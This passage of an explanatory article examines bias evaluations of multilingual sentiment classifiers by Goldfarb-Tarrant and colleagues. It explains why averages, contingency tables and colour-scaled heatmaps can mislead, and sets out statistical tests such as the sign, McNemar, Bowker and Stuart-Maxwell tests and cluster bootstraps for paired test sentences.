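In the contingency tables, the single-language model had few discordant pairs, spread evenly over the grid. The model with multilingual pre-training and Japanese reviews mostly shifted scores between neutral and positive or between neutral and negative, and never between positive and negative. The model with English reviews gave too many female sentences the top score. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point to the "right vertical bar" of its table, the column for pairs whose female sentence scored very positive.

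A developer could look for female words that push the last model towards its top score, but would have no reason to do so for the model whose errors cluster around neutral. The right column also includes pairs in which both sentences scored very positive. Those pairs lie on the diagonal, so only the cells above them in that column are evidence of bias.

### Chinese gender

The Chinese tables are the researchers' best example of models with similar averages but different behaviour. The single-language model had some gender bias, nearly all of it from one-point shifts. The multilingual model trained on Chinese reviews was much the same, with slightly more scattered errors. Training the multilingual model on English reviews instead produced frequent flips between the two ends of the scale.

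Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues describe the first and last of these models as having similar levels of bias and prefer the single-language one because its errors are "more reasonable". Elsewhere, they list Chinese among the languages in which cross-lingual transfer increased gender bias. The two descriptions are compatible only if "greater bias" covers the severity of the errors as well as the mean.

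Someone with only the chart of mean gaps would still have noticed a difference. The bias had changed direction, and the gaps were more widely spread. In the published version, the bars on the chart carry 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show how precisely the test sentences pin down the mean. For a given set of pairs, the interval widens with the spread of the gaps:

$$\text{mean gap} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

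The interval extends about 0.02 either side of the mean for hypothetical model A and about 0.04 for hypothetical model B. The wider interval would alert a reader to model B's extreme flips, but model C has the same variance and therefore the same interval. For Chinese, the table showed that large flips caused the extra spread.

### German race

German had the largest jump in either direction on the race chart. Replacing the single-language model with the multilingual one, while still training on German reviews, caused what Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call a "huge" increase in bias against minorities. Training on English reviews instead brought the mean gap back down, though not to its original level.

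They read the tables as showing that the multilingual model with German reviews wrongly gave very negative scores to sentences that named a minority. The model with English reviews behaved more like the single-language model, but many of its errors were flips from very positive to very negative. They concluded that only the single-language model behaved reasonably.

The researchers could not find out why the middle model was such an outlier. It may have learned to grade German reviews badly, and an unreliable classifier can react strongly to an irrelevant word. An F1 score for that model would help test this explanation, but the published accuracy table does not include one. Until somebody explains the outlier, it is weak evidence that multilingual text carries racial prejudice into German.

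### Bottom row or left column

The description of the German outlier also conflicts with the axes. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues locate its very negative scores for minorities in the "bottom row of matrix". According to their caption, the rows hold the privileged group's scores and the columns the minoritised group's. The bottom row therefore contains every pair whose privileged sentence scored very positive, whatever the minoritised sentence scored. A surplus of very negative scores for minorities should appear in the left column.

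The other descriptions fit the caption. The right column of the Japanese table holds very positive scores for women, and the lower left corner of the German one holds flips from very positive to very negative. The two axes can't simply have changed places in the German panels, because the bottom row would then hold very positive scores for minorities. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also used the phrase "bottom row" in the preprint of May 2023, so it did not enter during the final edit.

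The researchers may have seen a dark left column and mistakenly called it the bottom row, or the bottom row may have been dark and they misread what it meant. If the bottom row was dark, the classifier gave many sentences very positive scores when they mentioned an unmarked person and lower scores when they named a minority.

The mean gap can't show which pattern of scores produced it. Suppose that 100 pairs are spread evenly over the four cells below the diagonal in the left column. All the minoritised sentences score 1, and their privileged partners score 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the pairs are instead spread evenly over the four cells to the left of the diagonal in the bottom row, all the privileged sentences score 5, and their minoritised partners score 1, 2, 3 or 4. In both cases the mean gap is 2.5, with 25 pairs at each gap from 1 to 4.

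But the two errors would call for different investigations. The first would be a reason to examine the words for minorities, and the second a reason to look for something in the unmarked sentences that the classifier scores as very positive. Most of the emotion words in the test are unpleasant, which makes a large surplus of very positive scores less likely and a writing mistake more likely. This isn't decisive, because the researchers report flips from very positive for another German model. Checking the panel would settle the question, as would counting the pairs in those two strips of cells.

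### Averages and tables as evidence

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argue that researchers should not rely on averages alone, because summary statistics can make different distributions look identical. They also point out that the contingency table contains all the per-group results that Kiritchenko and Mohammad printed, and adds a breakdown by score.

The hypothetical models A, B and C are enough to prove the point about averages. The published examples illustrate it less cleanly, since the Chinese models also differed in direction and spread. Where the tables helped most was in describing the errors. The main findings about the amount of bias came from the averages:

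| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| BERT classifiers are less biased than word-count classifiers | mean gaps |
| Cross-lingual transfer increases bias in five of nine comparisons | mean gaps, with intervals |
| The average racial bias is never against the privileged group | mean gaps, with intervals |
| Word-count classifiers repeat particular flips, while BERT makes smaller and more varied ones | tables |
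| The Japanese model with English reviews gives too many women the top score | tables |
| The Chinese model with English reviews flips between extremes | tables, with a wider spread in the mean-gap chart |
| The German outlier gives minorities very negative scores | tables, with the row and column in doubt |

The intervals apply only to the second study. The caption of the corresponding chart in the first study describes the bars as showing the mean and variance, and variance alone does not show how uncertain the average is. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also wrote "variance" in the preprint of the second study, then changed it to "95% confidence interval" for publication. The first paper may contain the same mistake, but its published caption does not mention a confidence interval.

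The findings from the tables are less secure because they depend on judging colours by eye, and the captions in the second study note that the colour scale differs between models. The colours can still support a broad description, such as that errors fall beside the diagonal rather than in the corners. Without the counts, they are weaker evidence for claims about amounts, such as that the single-language Japanese model made few errors in total.

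### What the researchers recommended

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues end the first study by warning that a system could pass their bias test and still harm people, because the test does not cover every bias or every kind of text. They also note that their translators came from Japan, Germany, Spain and mainland China, so the results may not hold for Latin American Spanish, for example.

The second study recommends that developers test for bias again whenever they change the model or the data, because more data does not necessarily help. It also recommends examining results by sentiment label as well as on average, watching for biases that enter from other languages, paying particular attention to race, and considering distilled models.

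The advice to retest is well supported, since bias moved in different directions after the same engineering change. A consistent pattern also supports the emphasis on race, though only the race pairs usually compare a named group with a person whose group isn't named.

Distillation reduced racial bias in the cross-lingual models and gender bias in the single-language ones, and lowered the F1 score by only 0.01 on average. But it significantly increased gender bias in the cross-lingual models for German, Spanish and Chinese. A company using cross-lingual models for those languages could therefore increase gender bias by following the advice on distilled models to reduce racial bias.

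Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues are more cautious about causes. They write that either social biases transfer between languages or some artefact of multilingual training increases bias, and their experiment can't tell which. They had not expected racial bias to transfer, because it is specific to a culture. They suggest that prejudice may transfer when the same group is a target in both languages. Hostility to Arabs may appear in English text as well as German, while English text contains little about Okinawans. That would fit the increase in German and the lack of one in Japanese, but two languages are too few to test it.

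### Later work

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues released their evaluation code and, by their count, 1,525 models, including versions saved at different stages of training. Anyone could use these to rebuild the tables with numbers in the cells. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so, or to have repeated the experiments with new models. Vintar's Slovenian corpus and the tests by Kumar and colleagues continue the work on test sentences but not on the tables. *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing*, Goldfarb-Tarrant's 2024 doctoral thesis, restates both main findings, that multilingual transfer often makes fairness problems worse and that single-language transfer generally reduces them. She was lead author of both studies, so the thesis is not independent confirmation.

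Related work suggests that the second finding depends on the test. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for German. The German version of BERT was much more biased than the multilingual version on a dataset drawn from the German community, but the two were about equally biased on test sentences translated from English. The paper suggests that the German model had absorbed local stereotypes more thoroughly. The study measured bias in language models, not sentiment classifiers, and concerned other groups, so it doesn't refute the 2023 result. It is evidence against a general rule that single-language models are fairer.

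The choice between translated and local material affects much of this field. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) reviewed 106 papers published up to the end of 2024 and found that 61 used tests adapted at least partly from existing ones. Of the 124 tests examined, 65 involved people from the culture concerned but did not record what cultural problems came up, and 14 showed no attention to culture. The 2023 corpus compares well with these because its makers documented how they changed the templates and chose the groups. Gamboa and colleagues also note that in strongly gendered languages, changing a person's gender changes the endings of other words, so the two sentences differ in more than the group. That could affect the German and Spanish gender results.

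*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares English and Swahili, and finds that the same model produces different rates of stereotyping and different sentiment in each. It concludes that bias "transforms rather than transfers", with the largest differences on culturally specific subjects. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026) tests four multilingual sentiment classifiers on parallel texts in Bengali and English, and finds that they systematically weaken or exaggerate the emotion in the Bengali text. The social group did not change between the texts, which supports the possibility that some of the extreme flips in 2023 came from poor scoring of text in the target language.

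Other researchers have also cross-tabulated pairs, but printed the counts. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models that can write out their reasoning before answering. The models made yes-or-no predictions about income, reoffending and credit default from pairs of profiles that differed only in sex or race. Each of the nine combinations of model and task was run with and without the reasoning step. The grid below counts the pairs across all nine combinations by whether the two answers differed.

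| | Same answers with reasoning | Different answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers without reasoning | 37,208 | 3,508 |
| Different answers without reasoning | 620 | 68 |

Reasoning removed 620 disagreements and created 3,508. The flip rate rose from 1.7 to 8.6 per cent overall, and it rose in all nine combinations. The difference between the groups' average results, however, grew in four combinations, shrank in four and stayed about the same in one, and it never changed by more than 3.5 percentage points. This is stronger evidence that averages can miss a change in behaviour than the 2023 papers offer, because readers can check the counts.

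Like a flip rate, however, the grid doesn't show the direction of each flip, so Pan and colleagues can use its counts to test whether reasoning creates more flips than it removes, but not whether reasoning disadvantages one group.

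## How to test whether the direction is real

The colours in the 2023 tables suggest which group a classifier scores lower, but they don't show whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The cell counts are enough to test this.

### Comparing the two triangles

Discordant pairs seldom split exactly evenly between the two triangles, even when the group word has no systematic effect. The simplest test treats each discordant pair as a coin toss, equally likely to land in the lower triangle (minoritised sentence lower) or the upper one (privileged sentence lower). It ignores the diagonal, because equal scores favour neither side. With *L* pairs in the lower triangle and *U* in the upper,

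$$z = \frac{L-U}{\sqrt{L+U}}$$

The square root is the typical size of the difference between heads and tails in *L* + *U* fair tosses. With a fair coin, *z* is above 2 or below −2 about one time in twenty. Statisticians call this a sign test because it uses only the sign of each score gap.

Hypothetical model C had 300 pairs in the lower triangle and 180 in the upper, so *z* is 120/√480, or about 5.5. Tossing a fair coin 480 times would give a split at least this uneven about once in 23 million attempts. Model B had 30 pairs in the lower triangle and none in the upper, so its *z* is 30/√30, also about 5.5. The two models have the same *z* even though model B's shifts are four points each and model C's are only one point each.

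With few discordant pairs, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probabilities directly. The earlier ten-pair example had three pairs in the lower triangle and one in the upper, and four fair tosses split at least that unevenly 62.5 per cent of the time. Five discordant pairs can't give a result below the usual 5 per cent threshold even if they all fall on the same side, since the probability of that is 2/32, or 6.25 per cent.

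Near the threshold, the choice of method can change the result. A split of 16 to 6 has a probability of 5.3 per cent by the exact calculation and 3.3 per cent by the formula for *z*. The "mid-p" version, which counts half the probability of the observed split, gives 3.5 per cent. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* favours the formula and the mid-p version over the exact calculation.

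### McNemar's test

If the classifier has only two classes, each triangle is a single cell and the sign test becomes McNemar's test (1947). A researcher can also apply McNemar's test to a five-class table by merging the classes on either side of a cut-off. For example, if a manager follows up every review scored negative or very negative, the test compares the number of pairs in which only the minoritised sentence gets a follow-up with the number in which only the privileged sentence does.

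Bias researchers already use McNemar's test in this way. *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) applies it to pairs of texts that differ only in a social attribute, counting the pairs where a language model answers one text correctly and makes something up for the other. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) uses it to check whether language models answer exam questions differently when they adopt personas of a different sex, ethnicity or migrant status. Five of the 720 tests showed a significant difference, and two remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

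Five significant results in 720 tests are no evidence of bias. If there were no real differences and each test had a 5 per cent false-positive rate, about 36 would be significant by chance. The count may be far lower because many comparisons had too few discordant pairs for the test to detect anything.

### Testing the mean gap

The sign test ignores the size of the shifts, so it can disagree with the mean gap. The manual for Stata's *symmetry*, a command in a commercial statistics package, gives a trend test that takes size into account. With the classes numbered 1 to 5, and without an optional small-sample correction, it is equivalent to

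$$z = \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)\,n_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,n_{ij}}}$$

where *n*ᵢⱼ is the count in row *i* and column *j*. The top line is the sum of the score gaps, so the result is zero whenever the mean gap is zero.

Suppose a classifier scores the minoritised sentence one point lower in 300 pairs and four points higher in 100. The sign test gives a *z* of 10, which indicates bias against the minoritised group. The score gaps (privileged minus minoritised) add up to 300 − 400 = −100, and a test based on this sum gives a *z* of −2.3, which indicates bias against the privileged group. Both results are significant, but they point in opposite directions because the minoritised sentence scores lower more often yet has a higher average score.

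The test of the mean gap also depends on the numbers assigned to the classes. In one of Stata's examples, a study of oestrogen and cancer, the squared *z* is 14.43 when the four dose levels are numbered 1 to 4 and 11.19 when the approximate doses are used. Sentiment classes have no natural units, so a researcher who numbers them 1 to 5 should check whether other reasonable spacings give the same direction.

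### Bowker's test of symmetry

Adding up each triangle also hides where the shifts occur. Bowker's test, from 1948, compares each cell with its mirror image across the diagonal. For example, it compares the number of pairs in which the privileged sentence is neutral and the minoritised one negative with the number in which the scores are the other way round. The statistic adds up the results for all such comparisons:

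$$T_{\text{Bowker}} = \sum_{i<j}\frac{(n_{ij}-n_{ji})^2}{n_{ij}+n_{ji}}$$

Each term is the square of the *z* for one pair of mirror-image cells. A five-class table has ten such pairs, and the researcher drops any in which both cells are empty. The number of pairs left is the test's degrees of freedom, which determines how large the total must be to be significant. The 5 per cent threshold is about 18.3 with all ten pairs and about 7.8 with three.

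Stata's manual uses the example of a survey in which 344 Americans said whether they agreed with President Reagan's handling of foreign affairs, once before the Iran-Contra scandal became public and once after.

| Answers compared | Moved from first to second | Moved from second to first | Contribution to the statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree and disagree | 56 | 28 | 9.33 |
| Agree and unsure | 38 | 26 | 2.25 |
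| Disagree and unsure | 31 | 47 | 3.28 |

The first contribution, for example, is (56 − 28)²/84. The contributions add up to 14.87 with three degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce a total at least that large in about two of every thousand surveys. The test leaves out the 118 people who gave the same answer both times.

Most cells far from the diagonal of a sentiment table are likely to hold few pairs, and the threshold is unreliable when counts are small. Stata's documentation recommends an exact version of the test for such tables. Like the sign test, it assumes that each discordant pair is equally likely to fall on either side of the diagonal, but it allows each pair to fall only in its own cell or the mirror-image cell.

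### The Stuart-Maxwell test of equal margins

The Stuart-Maxwell test compares the table's row totals with its column totals to check whether the classifier gives the two groups the same overall distribution of scores. An ordinary test for comparing two distributions would be wrong here because it would treat the two sentences in a pair as unrelated.

The calculation starts with the difference between the row total and the column total for each class. These differences always add up to zero, so one class can be left out. If **d** lists the remaining differences,

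$$T_{\text{SM}} = \mathbf{d}^{\top}\mathbf{V}^{-1}\mathbf{d}$$

**V** is a matrix of variances and covariances. Its diagonal entry for class *i* is the row total plus the column total minus twice the table's diagonal count for that class, so it counts only discordant pairs. The entry for two different classes *i* and *j* is −(*n*ᵢⱼ + *n*ⱼᵢ). With five classes, the test normally has four degrees of freedom and a 5 per cent threshold of about 9.5.

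In the version of model C whose shifts are all between negative and neutral, the classifier scores 350 privileged and 230 minoritised sentences as neutral. The difference is 120 and its variance is 350 + 230 − 2 × 50 = 480, so the statistic is 120²/480, or 30. This equals the square of the sign test's *z* because only two classes are involved. The free Python library statsmodels includes the Stuart-Maxwell test as *Table2x2.homogeneity*, and its documentation notes that the test is equivalent to McNemar's when there are two classes.

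### When the tests disagree

With more than two classes, each test answers a different question.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Sign test | Does the minoritised sentence score lower as often as it scores higher? |
| Test of the mean gap | Do the two groups have the same average score? |
| Stuart-Maxwell | Do the two groups have the same overall distribution of scores? |
| Bowker | Is each change of score as common as its reverse? |

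Suppose a table of 1,000 pairs has 880 on the diagonal and 40 in each of three other cells: row 1, column 2; row 2, column 3; and row 3, column 1. Naming the minoritised group raises 40 very negative sentences to negative and 40 negative sentences to neutral, but drops 40 neutral sentences to very negative. Each of these three classes loses 40 sentences and gains 40, so the margins are equal. The 80 one-point rises cancel the 40 two-point drops, so the mean gap is zero.

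The triangles, however, hold 40 and 80 pairs, and the sign test gives a *z* of −3.7. Each of the three comparisons adds 40²/40 = 40 to Bowker's statistic, for a total of 120, far above the threshold for three degrees of freedom. The next table compares this cycle with model C (the earlier example of small drops and large rises) and with a "polarised" classifier, which lowers 100 minoritised sentences from neutral to negative and raises another 100 from positive to very positive.

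| 1,000 pairs | Lower, upper triangle | Mean gap | *z*, sign test | *z*, mean gap | Stuart-Maxwell | Bowker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 300, 180 | 0.12 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 30 | 30 |
| Cycle | 40, 80 | 0 | −3.7 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Polarised | 100, 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Small drops, large rises | 300, 100 | −0.10 | 10.0 | −2.3 | 400 | 400 |

In the last row, the drops run from neutral to negative and the rises from very negative to very positive.

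Henri Caussinus showed in 1965 that a table is symmetric only if it has equal margins and a property called quasi-symmetry (Nakamura, Nakagawa and Tahata, 2025, *Quasi-symmetry and geometric marginal homogeneity*). This explains how Bowker's test and the Stuart-Maxwell test can disagree. Quasi-symmetry allows one group to score lower overall, but for any three classes, multiplying the counts around a loop must give the same result clockwise and anticlockwise. In the cycle, one direction gives 40 × 40 × 40 and the other gives zero. The Stuart-Maxwell test can't detect this kind of asymmetry.

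A researcher therefore has to decide what "direction of bias" means before testing it, and preferably before seeing the table, because anyone who chooses afterwards could report the last classifier as biased against either group. If a company averages sentiment scores, the test of the mean gap is relevant. If it acts on a cut-off, McNemar's test at that cut-off is more useful. The Bowker and Stuart-Maxwell statistics have no sign, so after a significant result from either test, the researcher still has to find out which way the scores moved, and there may be no single direction.

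### A large statistic is not a large bias

*Delving into Multilingual Ethical Bias* (2025) compares how often language models refuse the same requests in different languages. It displays McNemar statistics as heatmaps and treats a higher value as greater bias. But the statistic also grows with the number of pairs. If model C were tested on 10,000 pairs and behaved in the same way, its statistic would rise from 30 to 300, although the model would be no more biased. Even with equal numbers of pairs, the statistic doesn't distinguish models B and C, which both get 30.

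To compare tables, statisticians use measures with a fixed range. Urasaki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2024), in *Visualization for departures from symmetry with the power-divergence-type measure*, use one that Tomizawa, Seo and Yamamoto proposed in 1998. It runs from 0, for a perfectly symmetric table, to 1, when one cell in every mirror-image pair is empty. If *D* is the number of discordant pairs, *p*ᵢⱼ = *n*ᵢⱼ/*D* is the share of them in each cell and *s*ᵢⱼ is the average of *p*ᵢⱼ and *p*ⱼᵢ, the measure is

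$$\Phi^{(\lambda)} = \frac{1}{2^{\lambda}-1}\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\left[\left(\frac{p_{ij}}{s_{ij}}\right)^{\lambda}-1\right]$$

The researcher chooses λ, which must be greater than −1, and uses a limit in place of the formula when λ is 0. When λ is 1, the formula simplifies to Bowker's statistic divided by the number of discordant pairs. Model C then scores 30/480, or about 0.06. The cycle has a mean gap of zero but scores 120/120, or 1, which is the maximum. Models A and B also score 1, because all their shifts go one way. The measure has no sign and doesn't depend on how far a score moves.

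Measures of asymmetry are also comparable only if they use the same formula and the same λ. In *A measure of departure from symmetry via the Fisher-Rao distance*, Urasaki, Kawamitsu and colleagues (2024) calculate several measures for tables in which shifts one way are 0.6 times as common as shifts the other way, as in model C. The power-divergence measure falls from 0.062 to 0.027 as λ goes from 1 to −1/2, while their own angle-based measure gives 0.161. They prefer theirs partly because it is more sensitive to slight asymmetry.

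### Ten discordant pairs can score 1

The power-divergence measure leaves out the diagonal. If a classifier gives equal scores in 990 of 1,000 pairs and the other ten all fall in the lower triangle, the measure is 1, the same as for model A with its 120 discordant pairs. Urasaki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) explain in the published version of *Visualization for Departures from Symmetry with the Power-Divergence-Type Measure* that symmetry puts no restriction on the diagonal, so the measure describes only the observations off it. A bias test therefore has to report the share of discordant pairs beside the measure. That share is 1 per cent for the first classifier and 12 per cent for model A.

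Beh and Lombardo (2022) instead divide Bowker's statistic by the total number of pairs. Ten discordant pairs in a thousand then give 0.01, and model A gives 0.12. Doubling every count doubles both Bowker's statistic and the number of pairs, so the result stays the same, although Urasaki and colleagues object that the scaling of this version depends on sample size. The two versions differ in whether the divisor includes the pairs on the diagonal.

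Chance affects both versions. Even if the group word has no systematic effect, each pair of mirror-image cells adds 1 to Bowker's statistic on average, unless both cells are empty. With ten such comparisons and 40 discordant pairs, the average value of the measure is 10/40, or 0.25, when λ is 1. With 480 discordant pairs, it is about 0.02. A small test can therefore look more asymmetric than a large one just because it is smaller.

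Urasaki and colleagues' own example, a five-by-five table of the decaffeinated coffee brands that 541 people bought on two occasions, has this problem. Bowker's statistic is 20.4 and 205 people changed brand, so the measure is about 0.10. The asymmetry is significant at the 5 per cent level, but a symmetric market would be expected to produce about 0.05 by chance, which is about half of the measured value.

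A measure that uses only discordant pairs is also undefined when there are none. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests whether language models refuse paired requests unevenly, excludes models without discordant prompts from some of its tests. Those models' answers never changed, so an average over the rest omits the most consistent models.

### A directional measure of the margins

Tamura and Shinoda (2025), in *A Directional Measure of Marginal Inhomogeneity for Square Contingency Tables*, propose a measure that runs from −1 to 1 and compares only the margins. They treat the classes as steps that each group climbs from the bottom. At each step, they calculate the share of those who have got that far that stop there. If *r*ᵢ is this share for the rows and *c*ᵢ the share for the columns, two quantities describe the difference at step *i*:

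$$A_i = r_i(1-c_i), \qquad B_i = c_i(1-r_i)$$

The measure is a weighted average over every step except the last, where everyone left must stop:

$$\Phi = \frac{4}{\pi}\sum_i w_i\left(\arctan\frac{A_i}{B_i}-\frac{\pi}{4}\right), \qquad w_i = \frac{A_i+B_i}{\sum_k (A_k+B_k)}$$

If the column group is more likely to stop at every step, its scores are lower and the measure is negative. This sign matches Tamura and Shinoda's results and their description of the measure, but the formula printed in their paper gives the opposite sign.

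Their example is a trial of a sleeping drug. Researchers sorted patients by how long they took to fall asleep, from under 20 minutes to over an hour, before and after two weeks of treatment. With the times before treatment in the rows and the times after treatment in the columns, a negative value means that patients fell asleep sooner.

| Group | Patients | Measure | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
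| Drug | 119 | −0.655 | −0.806 to −0.503 |
| Placebo | 120 | −0.453 | −0.591 to −0.316 |

Both groups improved. Tamura and Shinoda conclude that the difference between the groups was not significant because the intervals overlap. But two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly. Dividing the difference by its standard error, calculated from the two intervals, gives a *z* of about 1.9. This narrowly misses the 5 per cent threshold, so their conclusion holds, though not for the reason they give.

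In a sentiment table with the privileged group in the rows, a negative value means lower scores for the minoritised group. The mean gap has the opposite sign.

The measure works less well when the shift affects only part of the scale. Suppose that in the version of model A where 120 minoritised sentences drop from neutral to negative, both groups have 200 very negative, 100 positive and 100 very positive sentences. No minoritised sentence scores higher than its partner, yet the measure is only about −0.03. The minoritised sentences are more likely to stop at negative, but those that get past it are less likely to stop at neutral, and the two effects nearly cancel. Model C can have the same margins and would then get the same value.

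In *Visualizing departures from marginal homogeneity for square contingency tables with ordered categories*, Shinoda, Yoshimoto and Tahata (2023) point out that an earlier directional measure can be zero even when the margins differ, and that any single summary can hide different behaviour at different levels. They plot each cut-off separately instead. A five-class sentiment table has only four cut-offs, so a researcher can print all four differences.

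### Pairs from one template are not independent

All of these tests treat the pairs as independent, but the 1,440 gender pairs in the English corpus come from just eleven templates, and each of the seven emotional templates supplies 200 of them. If the wording of one template puts its sentences close to the boundary between two classes, the same change of pronoun may move dozens of them across it. Those pairs provide much less information than the same number of unrelated pairs would.

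Suppose that model C's 1,000 pairs come from five templates:

| Template | Pairs | Lower triangle | Upper triangle | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 120 | 10 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 200 | 80 | 20 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 200 | 50 | 50 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 200 | 30 | 40 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 200 | 20 | 60 | −0.20 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 180 | 0.12 |

If we treat the pairs as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the mean gap is 0.08 to 0.16. This makes the bias against the minoritised group look certain, even though only two of the five templates show it.

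A cluster bootstrap takes the templates into account. The researcher draws five templates at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all 200 pairs from each. One draw might contain template 1 twice and template 4 not at all. The researcher calculates the mean gap for the draw, repeats this thousands of times and takes the range of the middle 95 per cent of the results. With five templates there are only 3,125 possible draws, so the researcher can calculate the range exactly. It runs from −0.10 to 0.38, which is more than five times as wide as before and includes zero.

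No test is needed to establish that the classifier scored the minoritised sentences lower on average in these 1,000 pairs. The wider interval is for judging whether the classifier would also do so with other templates, which anyone who wants to use it on real text needs to know.

Resampling individual pairs would not solve the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that a bootstrap over correlated rows understates the uncertainty just as an ordinary test does. For 670 model answers to 52 prompts, without individual records, the paper calculates the interval as if there were only 52 observations. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, has a function that resamples whole clusters.

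The interval widens more when the groups are larger and their members are more similar. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares language models' research proposals using 1,200 pairs in 200 groups of six. Resampling whole groups widened the intervals by 11 to 27 per cent and left the ranking of the models unchanged. The effect can be much larger with 200 pairs per template. If the score gaps within each template had a correlation of only 0.05, the variance of the mean would be about 11 times as large as for independent pairs (1 + 199 × 0.05), and Model C's *z* would fall from 5.5 to about 1.7.

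Leaving out one template at a time is a useful further check. Without template 1, the mean gap in the example falls from 0.12 to 0.01. *SameFact* (2026), which tests whether language models respond consistently to the same safety facts, resamples its 43 families of templates and also leaves out each family in turn. Its main results hold under both checks.

Resampling becomes unreliable when there are very few templates. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models learn during training, computes intervals by resampling templates and then items within each template. Because it has only three or four templates, it also reports intervals that ignore the templates, and treats neither set as definitive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formulas for clustered data also fail in small evaluations, and recommends a Bayesian model that represents the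 clusters explicitly.

The researcher can adapt the sign test in the same way, by tossing one coin per template instead of one per pair. If the coin lands heads, the researcher reverses the sign of every gap in that template. The result is how often the total is at least as far from zero as the real one, which in the example is half the time. With five templates, the result can never be below 2/32, or 6.25 per cent, however consistent the bias.

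With eleven templates, the lowest possible p-value from the template-level sign test is 2/2,048, or about 0.001. Kiritchenko and Mohammad set their threshold at 0.05/438, or about 0.0001, so no submission could have met it under this test. They instead used a t-test that treated the 1,584 gender comparisons as independent.

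## What the colours show and hide

All these tests need the counts in the cells, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues published only colours. The strength of a colour depends on the panel's scale as well as on the classifier.

### From counts to colours

A heatmap draws a table as a grid of squares, with a stronger colour for a larger count. On the simplest scale, an empty cell is white, the largest cell gets the full colour, and every other cell gets colour in proportion to its count:

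$$\text{saturation}_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_{\max}}$$

Plotting software usually takes *n*ₘₐₓ from the table it is drawing, so each panel has its own scale. Suppose two models are tested on the same 1,000 pairs. Each model gives equal scores in 800 pairs, and in 40 it scores the minoritised sentence negative and the other sentence neutral. The first model has 200 pairs in its fullest cell, while the second has 400, in the cell where both sentences score very negative. The cell with 40 pairs gets 20 per cent of the full colour in the first panel and 10 per cent in the second. The second model looks half as biased in that cell only because it gives more sentences the lowest score.

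Colours say even less about amounts if the researcher leaves out the diagonal and scales each panel to the largest remaining cell:

| Cell off the diagonal | First model | Second model | Colour in both panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 5 | 50 | 25% |
| Middle | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| Largest | 20 | 200 | 100% |

The two panels look identical, although the first model has 35 discordant pairs and the second has 350.

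Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues seem to have kept the diagonal, since they tell readers that an unbiased model would have all its values there. The colours then give some idea of how common discordant pairs are, but not a reliable one. Suppose the largest cell has 300 pairs and each of the 20 cells off the diagonal has 15. Each of those 20 cells gets only 5 per cent of the full colour, but together they hold as many pairs as the largest cell. A model with the same largest cell but a fifth as many discordant pairs, all 60 of them in one cell, would look worse because that cell would get 20 per cent of the full colour.

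A heatmap understates evenly spread errors more than any other kind. This matters for the single-language Japanese model, because the researchers describe its gender errors as few and evenly spread.

Very small counts are also hard to see. If the largest cell has 800 pairs, a cell with five gets about 0.6 per cent of the full colour and looks empty. The researchers write that the multilingual Japanese model with local reviews does not flip scores between positive and negative, but readers can't check whether the cells for those flips are empty or contain a few pairs.

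### The warnings in the captions

In the first study, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn that they did not normalise the saturations across languages and models, and that the colours are "not a proxy for aggregate comparative bias". But the warning is in the appendix, under the full set of grids. The figure in the main text places the word-count classifiers beside BERT for Japanese and German, and its caption identifies only which triangle means bias against which group. Someone who reads only the main text could reasonably conclude that the darker panel shows the more biased model.

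The second study includes the warning in the main-text caption, which reads "Colour saturations are different scales for different models", and again in the appendix, which says that the colours show "the pattern across sentiment scores".

Without counts or a colour key with values, readers can't undo the scaling. Just the count in each panel's darkest cell would have let them make rough estimates of the rest.

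### How accurately people read colour

Even with a key, people read quantities less accurately from colour than from length. In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) showed 105 people single marks on a screen and asked them to estimate one property at a time, such as length or saturation, as a percentage of its full range. Participants saw the full range beforehand but not during the task. The study reports errors on a logarithmic scale, which the table below converts into percentage points.

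| Property | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Length | 11 |
| Saturation | 15 |
| Lightness | 21 |
| Random guessing | 27 |

If the largest cell in a panel has 200 pairs, an error of 15 points is 30 pairs, so a reader could easily mistake a cell of 40 pairs for one of 70.

In another part of the experiment, participants judged whether two marks were the same or different. The smallest difference in saturation they could detect grew in proportion to the strength of the colour. Two dark cells therefore have to differ by more pairs than two pale ones before a reader notices.

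The experiment used only red, on uncalibrated screens, while the 2023 panels were at least partly blue. Many heatmaps also run from white to a dark colour, which changes lightness as well as saturation. When Lee and colleagues varied lightness at random, the typical error for saturation rose from 15 to 22 points, but on these heatmaps the two change together, which might help readers.

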